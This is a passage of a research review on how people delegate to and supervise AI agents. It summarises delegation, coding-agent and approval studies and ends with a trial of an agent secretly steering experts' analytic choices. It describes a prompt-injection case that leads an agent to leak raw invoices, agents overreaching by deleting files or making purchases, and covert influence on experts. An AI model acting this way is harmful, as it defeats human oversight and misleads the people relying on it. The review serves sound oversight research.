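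People chose sensibly among easy photographs, delegating the easier ones less often. Among hard photographs, which fewer than 70% of unaided workers labelled correctly, difficulty made no difference to how often people delegated. They delegated roughly 18% of these photographs, whether almost all unaided workers got them wrong or more than half got them right.

In a second experiment, with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues tested whether a better strategy for delegating would improve accuracy. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For another group, the software delegated those photographs automatically. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher with the automatic rule than when people chose freely what to delegate. People largely followed the advice, but its 1.9-point gain could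 be due to chance. Neither group did clearly better than the classifier alone. The researchers concluded that people were willing enough to delegate but did not know well enough when they were wrong.

The comparison put the workers at a slight disadvantage. The classifier had a numerical estimate of its chances on every photograph, while the workers had only a feeling about their own answer and a single overall figure for the classifier. They might have delegated better if they could have seen the classifier's confidence on each photograph. Their sense of their own accuracy was also informative. On the photographs they kept, they were right 87% of the time when most certain and 43% when least certain.

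The classifier produced one label at a time and took no further action. Delegating a longer job requires the same kind of judgement, but that judgement is probably harder to make. The traveller in the earlier example would have to estimate how well she could rebook a whole trip herself.

She would also have to tell the agent what she wants, which a person who only receives advice doesn't have to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues had people instruct a machine to report die rolls for them, and higher reports earned more money. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal, such as putting profit ahead of accuracy, than when they had to state exactly what the machine should report. The machine only reported numbers, but people normally give AI agents vague goals too. An experiment that compares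 an agent with a more tightly specified tool may therefore be comparing different requests as well as different systems.

### Quiz teams that did both

The fullest comparison of taking advice with handing over action comes from two trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran in June 2025, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round or game, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Participants in an open competition had built these agents, some from a single language model call and others from a chain of up to four. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. The players knew them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to learn from experience which were good.

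Each of the 24 games alternated between two kinds of question. In a tossup, a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and bar all its members from trying that question again. The AI teammates answered without human approval, so a team that left them switched on was delegating to them.

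A team could withdraw that permission for the rest of a game by muting an AI teammate, either at the start or between questions. When a question mentioned a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

The team that won a tossup received a three-part bonus question. As in a standard advice experiment, the players settled on an answer before they saw their AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations. Muted agents still took part in the bonus questions, so a team could stop an agent from acting and still consult its advice.

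Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The delegation decisions are responses to tossups, recorded with whether each agent was muted at the time. Teams actively muted an agent only about 150 times.

Muting agents helped eight of the nine teams score more points per game than the researchers estimate they would have scored with their agents left on. As a group, the teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every agent would perform. By the same standard, they timed their mutes poorly, with 73% coming too late, 18% too early (by an average of 9.8 questions) and 9% at the best moment.

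Muting an agent late by this standard is not necessarily a mistake. A team can hardly learn that an agent interrupts badly without letting it do so at least once, and by then the ideal moment has passed. Some of the timing figures also conflict. The paper reports that teams muted the agent 3.4 questions too early on average, but if only 18% were early, by 9.8 questions each, they could make the average earlier by no more than 1.8 questions. The finding that most teams gained from muting is probably more reliable than the exact timing.

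On the bonus questions, the players' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A judge who always picked a correct AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.6%. Over-reliance, which here means giving up a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer, occurred in 1.7% of the cases where it was possible. Under-reliance, which means keeping a wrong first answer although an AI teammate had supplied the right one, occurred in 3.9%. (These rates are approximate too, because their denominators, 666 and 998, add up to more than the 1,440 bonus answers.)

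About half of the under-reliance came from 31 cases in which one AI teammate agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one. The players stuck to their mistake in 64.5% of these cases. A second AI opinion can therefore hurt as well as help, because people may treat agreement with themselves as confirmation. With practice, though, players got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, and the share of cases in which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournaments.

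It would be tempting to set the 73% beside the 3.9% and conclude that people are far worse at delegating than at taking advice. The two figures are not on one scale, for several reasons:

- The 73% is a share of the mutes that teams made. The 3.9% is a share of the opportunities to correct a wrong answer, most of which the teams took.
- A mute applies to every remaining tossup in the game, while adopting an answer affects one part of one question.
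- The researchers judged mutes against perfect knowledge of the future. They judged adopted answers by whether a correct answer was already on the screen.
- A mute one question after the ideal moment counts as late, just like a mute ten questions after it. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how much the delay cost.

Researchers could in principle compare the modes on a common scale by calculating how many points per question a team lost in each, relative to the best choice it could have made with what it knew at the time. Tossups and bonuses would still differ in time pressure and in the penalty for a wrong answer.

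These AI teammates were closer to agents than the image classifier was, because they decided when to act and a bad decision lost the team points. But each action was a single answer, so nobody had to monitor a long task or repair one that had gone wrong.

### A coding assistant and a coding agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared an assistant with an agent that actually acted over many steps. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the programmer does most of the work, whereas the agent, OpenHands, edits files, runs commands and browses the web by itself. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The researchers based the research and bug-fixing tasks on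 problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that people had something to contribute.

The students completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Successful sessions averaged 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 27.9 minutes with the agent. The agent sessions needed the student's attention for only 12.5 of those minutes, to read the agent's work and write a new instruction each time it stopped. One student complained of just sitting there while it worked. The researchers compared the 12.5 minutes with the whole Copilot session, so their comparison doesn't show that the agent saved time. The averages also come from only about five successful Copilot sessions and 12 successful agent sessions.

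Handing over the work changed what the students had to do. With Copilot, they installed the necessary software, ran the code and looked for errors themselves. With the agent, they mostly left these tasks to it, then asked what it had changed and told it what to fix. One student had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another was surprised to receive ten new files, each more than a thousand lines long.

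This fits the out-of-the-loop account. The students reported a lighter mental load with the agent, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. The sample is small enough that this difference could be chance. One student said Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. People learn how a suggestion works when they have to repair it by hand, and may learn very little when an agent repairs its own mistakes.

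The students tended to rate the agent as more competent than a human programmer, but they tended to prefer Copilot for future work. On average, they were no more satisfied with the agent than with Copilot, although the agent had helped them finish more tasks.

The results don't show how well the students corrected the agent. Four in ten sessions with it ended without a correct solution, but a student may have missed an error, or noticed it and run out of time. Chen and colleagues also can't attribute the difference in results to autonomy alone, because the two products had different screens, and students could choose the model behind Copilot's chat but not the one behind OpenHands. Copilot's chat panel also included an agent mode that proposed edits and commands, so the products differed less in autonomy than one would expect from their labels. Some of the researchers work for the company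 that makes OpenHands. The sessions took place in April and May 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The change in what the students did is more likely to have lasted, because it follows from whether the student or the agent runs the code.

### Saying one would delegate

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) offered taking advice and delegating as answers to the same question. They showed 56 engineering students seven short videos of everyday activities and asked about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. The students answered, saw what they took to be an AI model's answer, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate the job completely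 if they needed a summary of a similar video.

Across the 392 trials, the students chose checking 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing an option closer to full delegation were about 15 times as high. With that increase in odds, a 20% chance of such a choice would become about 79%.

High trust still did not usually lead to full delegation. The students gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 trials and wanted to keep some control in 79% of them. Even at the maximum rating, they chose checking 37 times and full delegation 27 times. They chose full delegation only three times with a rating of 2 or below, so trust in this experiment looks almost necessary for handing over a task, though far from sufficient.

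The students also became more willing to delegate from one video to the next, although their trust did not rise over the session. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether the students were learning, getting used to the system or getting tired. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a researcher who measures only trust would miss part of the decline in oversight.

The system did not act in this study, and nobody handed anything over. The students only said what they would do in a future task, and their choice had no consequences. This matters most for the popular middle option, checking the summary. Saying that one would check takes no effort, but actually checking means watching the video, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. The 58.7% is best read as the share of cases in which people think checking is appropriate.

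### Letting the AI limit the choices

Fügener's workers struggled because they had to judge when to hand over to the AI. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, removed the need for that judgement. They recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each. In each game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares, and the player puts out one burning square per turn to save as many squares as possible.

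An AI trained to play the game scored each burning square from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to put out that fire. The player could choose only squares whose scores were close enough to the best score, give or take a small random adjustment. For example, if three squares score 1.00, 0.94 and 0.70 and the permitted gap is 0.1, the player can choose either of the first two. A gap of 0 leaves only the highest-scoring square, so in effect the AI plays, and a gap of 1 leaves every burning square available.

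The AI was much better at the game than people. With the best setting, a gap of around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who chose freely and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The researchers tried about 45 settings, so the best result is probably partly due to luck, and the true advantage over the AI may be smaller. Still, players did at least about as well as the AI while making a choice on many turns, which Fügener's workers did not manage when they decided for themselves what to delegate.

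The game took many steps, and the player carried out all of them. The AI only blocked some actions, and the player could not overrule it. This is nearly the reverse of an agent that asks for approval, where the system proposes an action and the person can block it. The filter worked because the AI's rankings were good. If it had ranked the best square low, the player could not have corrected the error.

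In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a model once they could adjust it slightly, which suggests that players might accept such a narrow choice. Straitouri and colleagues recorded only moves and scores, not how players felt about the options they had lost.

### Task, model and interface

None of these studies holds everything else constant while varying whether the system's proposal appears on a screen or takes effect. The table shows how close each comes.

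| Study | Did the system act over several steps? | What else differed between the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on degrees of automation | In some of them | Often several stages of the job at once |
| Fügener and colleagues | No, it labelled single photographs | What each side knew about its own chances |
| Gor and colleagues | No, it gave single answers at moments it chose | Question format, time pressure and penalties |
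| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Model, interface and familiarity |
| Chiatti and colleagues | No, people only stated an intention | Nothing, but the choice had no consequences |
| Straitouri and colleagues | No, the player took every action | Little apart from the number of options |

The most direct test would keep the model, task and screen the same and randomly assign whether the system waits for the person to act on its proposal or acts on it at once. The experiments on degrees of automation come closest to this, but their machines and failures are unlike those of AI agents. The coding study used a real agent, but the whole product changed along with the agent's autonomy.

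In both kinds of study, people got better results when the machine did more, and there are signs that they understood less of what it was doing. A study of twenty students can't establish this trade-off on its own. But the older experiments in simulated control rooms give reason to expect it, and differences between Copilot and OpenHands can't explain why it appeared there.

Trust only partly explains what people hand over to a system. The engineering students usually wanted to check the work of a system they trusted. The students who tried the coding agent thought highly of its competence but tended to prefer Copilot for future work. In both studies, people may have judged a system's competence separately from how much it should do alone. The quiz rules also let teams make this distinction, since a team could mute an agent and still see its advice. A general trust questionnaire would not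 separate the two judgments.

People also have different information for correcting an AI when they take its advice than when they delegate to it. A quiz team considering advice could compare the AI's answer with its own before either was scored. When it delegated, it had to judge the agent mainly by its earlier answers, some of which had already lost the team points. People who delegate may therefore correct a system later than people who take its advice, even if they are equally careful. The delay loses a few points in a quiz, where each question is separate, but in a longer job an agent may build further work on an error before anyone sees it.

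## Laboratory studies of people supervising AI agents

To measure whether people catch an agent's mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are, so they usually plant them, for example by making a program ignore refunds, or choose tasks and recorded runs in which the agent goes wrong. They then ask people to approve, edit or judge the agent's work, and count the errors they miss. Many also include correct work and count how often people reject it, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error without showing any judgement.

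People supervising AI agents miss many errors in the agents' plans, proposed actions and finished results. Their confidence does not reliably indicate whether they have missed an error.

### Editing plans and steering actions

In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared, and acted only in a simulation. For each task it wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided the participants into four groups that differed in what participants could change.

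| What people could do | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| Approve or change each action | 3.8 | 53% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, and the differences in correct results could all be due to chance. But there were large effects on individual tasks, in both directions.

The currency task called for two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent performed only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. Nobody got a correct result without being able to edit the plan, and only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it got one. For the Japan trip, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was correct at most 6% of the time when people couldn't change the agent's actions,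 and 22% to 23% of the time when they could.

On the alarm task, letting people edit the agent's plan lowered its success rate from the 95% it achieved by itself to 75%. The plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip had top marks from the start, so any significant edit could only make them worse. Still, 104 of the 121 people who could change plans changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them. Some participants found the plans too detailed, but the agent needed details to fill in its actions, so deleting steps that seemed unnecessary may have removed something important. Participants also couldn't see which action a step would produce until the agent began to act, when it was too late to change the plan.

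Flawed plans misled people because they looked good. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the good and the flawed ones. All the plans were neatly structured and covered most of the request. Some flaws were also invisible to anyone thinking about the goal, since a step telling the agent to make two exchanges makes sense to a human reader. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

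People's judgement was probably not quite as bad as this suggests, because the researchers asked about the outcome, which a plan's marks did not always predict. The credit card plan was flawed, yet the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, while the trip plan had top marks and almost always led to the wrong result. Approving a plan is therefore weak protection against errors, even for someone who judges plans well. About a third of the tasks whose plans had top marks still went wrong, nearly always because the agent chose an invalid action or filled in a detail incorrectly.

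People who could edit the agent's plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who could change its actions reported more effort. Both groups were less confident in the stage they had worked on than people who left everything to the agent. Their lower confidence did not make them better at recognising failures. After the agent had finished, participants judged correctly whether to trust the result about 65% of the time, whatever their role. Their answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ reliably by role either.

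The three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality, and it doesn't show that people are careless when the stakes are high.

### Approving single actions

Checking actions one by one can fail even when the person reads each request carefully, because an action may be wrong only because of an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks unusual.

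The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 such requests each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
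| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Stating it made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either display. They also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description.

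In other cases, supervisors can see the action but must decide whether it goes too far. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved these seven actions 40% of the time.

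That figure covers different kinds of decisions. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted, since a traveller might be glad of the call even though she hadn't requested it. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% who let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

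Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and later approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw. They may have felt protected by their rules. However, Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

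People who wrote rules felt about as much in control as those who decided on every action, although they stopped fewer unwanted actions. Approval settings, like the small adjustments in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, may give people a feeling of control that doesn't depend on how much they prevent.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

A person can also watch an agent work and step in only when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using mock shopping, social media and video sites. The sites contained 16 "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. Letting the recording run counted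 as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

Of the 16 designs, people overseeing the agent avoided ten more often than people working alone did, four equally often and two less often. The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements, for a total of 14 out of 16. Each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the results for individual designs are rough.

Some of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier phase without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the remaining five. Overseers avoided those 11 designs at least 90% of the time. They did much worse on the five where Operator had left the decision to the user:

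| Design | People alone avoided it | People overseeing the agent avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded checkbox | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Agents that handle routine steps themselves and refer sensitive ones to the user have a problem, because people may be easiest to fool on the sensitive ones. Many participants accepted registration that looked compulsory, because they were used to it from other websites.

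Overseers often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, by skipping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Skipping is a sensible precaution, and the researchers counted it as success, but it leaves the task undone. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

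Participants also looked mainly at what the agent had chosen. One person accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the website that the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent did things, which left them less attention for the page. This narrow focus comes partly from the use of recordings, which show only the pages the agent opened. A person watching a live agent could open another tab and look around, though it is unclear how many would.

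### Silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people find errors that cause no visible failure, which can survive every earlier stage and reach the finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described sending prompts and approving commands and caring only whether the end result worked. Some did this deliberately when little was at stake. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, as one did after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

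People may not always notice that they have stopped checking, so researchers can't rely on asking them. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore watched 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it had a defect that the automatic checks missed. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, so they could hardly ignore a visible failure. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

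Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for one defect to 9 in 12 for another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.3 for the defects they fixed and 4.1 for those they missed.

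They were not simply idle. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges, and the defect made it ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, though cancellations were part of the task. A charge of $50 with a refund of $50 would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero. The researchers followed each of the 71 cases to see how far participants got:

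| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways, one by reading the code. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. These people remember checking, which may explain why they feel sure, but their checks would have given the same reassuring result with or without the defect. In five cases, the output on the screen revealed the defect, but people didn't see what it meant.

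Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave a higher thoroughness rating to the task where they had succeeded. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that checking for longer finds more defects.

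Programming skill seemed to help, with success rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, although they made extra checks no more often than before. Their checks were more specific, and they interpreted them better. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The 28% is probably closer to the rate at work, where people don't get this feedback and may never discover a silent defect.

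A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a result to rely on.

### Finding errors in the record of an agent's work

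Programmers can check an agent's code by running tests, but someone who asks an agent to look something up on the web may have only the answer and a trace, which is a record of how the agent reached that answer. A trace typically lists the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such traces using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

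In the initial study, people ran several tasks at once and could intervene at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Many found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and one saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

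The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge finished answers:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so part of the difference may be due to some tasks being harder. However, participants' written comments support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues made much the same mistake with plausible plans. A sensible series of steps can still include a misread price, which a summary of the steps may omit.

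For the last study, the team combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a much newer model than the one He and colleagues used.

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds for each error found, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published percentages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected right answers twice with the ordinary trace and never with the new interface.

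When participants missed an error, they were more confident on average with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary trace (3.6). One likely reason is that the researchers based the list on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met appeared with a green tick. Although the interface made the agent's work easier to review, it could also make such mistakes look as though somebody had already checked them.

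Twelve people are too few to rule out an improvement in accuracy. Participants could also search the web themselves, and many simply did the task again, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. In everyday use, few people would spend four minutes redoing a task they had delegated to save time.

### Laboratory conditions and everyday use

These miss rates are not clearly higher than those for predictive tools. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. Apart from Tang and colleagues, none of the researchers compared supervision with people doing the task alone, and none compared it with advice from a predictive tool on the same task. The clearer difference is that a person who receives one recommendation knows which claim to check, whereas most of the programmers who missed a silent defect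 never tested the faulty code.

Participants also had little to lose. In the study by He and colleagues, they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and correct result, and one of the programmers said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. People spending their own money might be more careful. They would also know things that participants in an invented task cannot, such as which day their meeting is. But they might also decide that a flawed result is good enough. One participant in the browser study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and accepted the result anyway. Researchers using a fixed answer key have to count that as an error, and such a key is even less useful when experts choose between several defensible options.

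The age of the models affects some results more than others. In He and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the failures that followed a top-rated plan were invalid actions. Newer agents probably produce these less often, so the experiment's success rates are out of date. The model matters less to whether people notice a planted defect, although newer agents may make errors unlike the planted ones.

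These studies probably differ most from everyday use in how often something was wrong. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues broke the rules, and two-thirds of the programs that Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants had a defect. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were forbidden, and people behaved as they did with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would stop about 8 of the 10 but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. About 19 of every 20 refusals would then be mistakes, and people would have good reason to start approving almost everything.

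The sessions were too short for that to happen. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and included at most 18 decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that a single session in real use can bring hundreds of approval prompts, and that some people turn on auto-approve to avoid them. Those people won't see requests that they might have refused in a laboratory.

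## Trials in which professionals work with AI agents

Few people in those laboratory studies were experts in the work they were checking. Professionals should be better at noticing errors and may have firmer views about how to do the job. Studies of professionals suggest that expertise helps people understand and question an agent's work, but that they still miss more errors than one might hope. Expertise also does little to stop an agent's preferences from influencing their choices when several options are defensible.

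### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. The trial tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

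Ninety percent of the participants rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test of causal inference, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). However, a German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), states that just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis.

The analysts' task was to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by 3% to 4%, and whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The analysts had to make four decisions, including how to define productivity, which the board had not done. The table shows the two options for each decision and how often the analysts chose the one the agent favoured. Turner (2026)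 describes the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and 新智元 reports how often the analysts chose each favoured option.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences | 82% |
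| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which was enough to decide whether the service met the board's target.

A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to raise the question and make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, but it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts weren't told about any of this, and none of them guessed.

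Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the agent. Some would have picked the same option anyway, so the 86% overstates how many decisions the agent changed. The researchers therefore calculated how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

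The two figures fit together if analysts took whatever the agent favoured in 72 of every 100 decisions and made up their own minds in the other 28. The coin would match half of those 28 by luck:

72 + (28 ÷ 2) = 86

KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts therefore probably had no view to change. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already expressed a preference, analysts changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it and then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

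IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation to the board. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. In the registered analysis, the estimated effect was 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

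The researchers think there was little left to judge by the time analysts made their final recommendation, because the estimate had either reached the board's target or missed it. But the agent had already shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who accepted the agent's advice on the four technical questions and then resisted it on the last one would therefore have kept less control than it seemed.

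Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result. KIberblick points out that this team registered its plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is far too large to come from the choice of analysis. It matters more for the final recommendation, where a slightly different analysis could have changed whether the result was statistically significant. The exploratory result was not one of the registered estimates, so it needs to be replicated.

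### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions reported an average confidence in their conclusions of 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 73 for the others.

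A board could not have told from these answers how much the agent had contributed. It would still be unfair to call the answers dishonest, because the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately and had been asked for their reasons. An argument for measuring yield per hectare can be good even if an agent suggested it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

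People may be no better at noticing other kinds of influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as the students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their own judgement. According to KIberblick, the same mechanism, known as anchoring, was at work in the trial with Claude Code, because Claude Code usually made the first suggestion.

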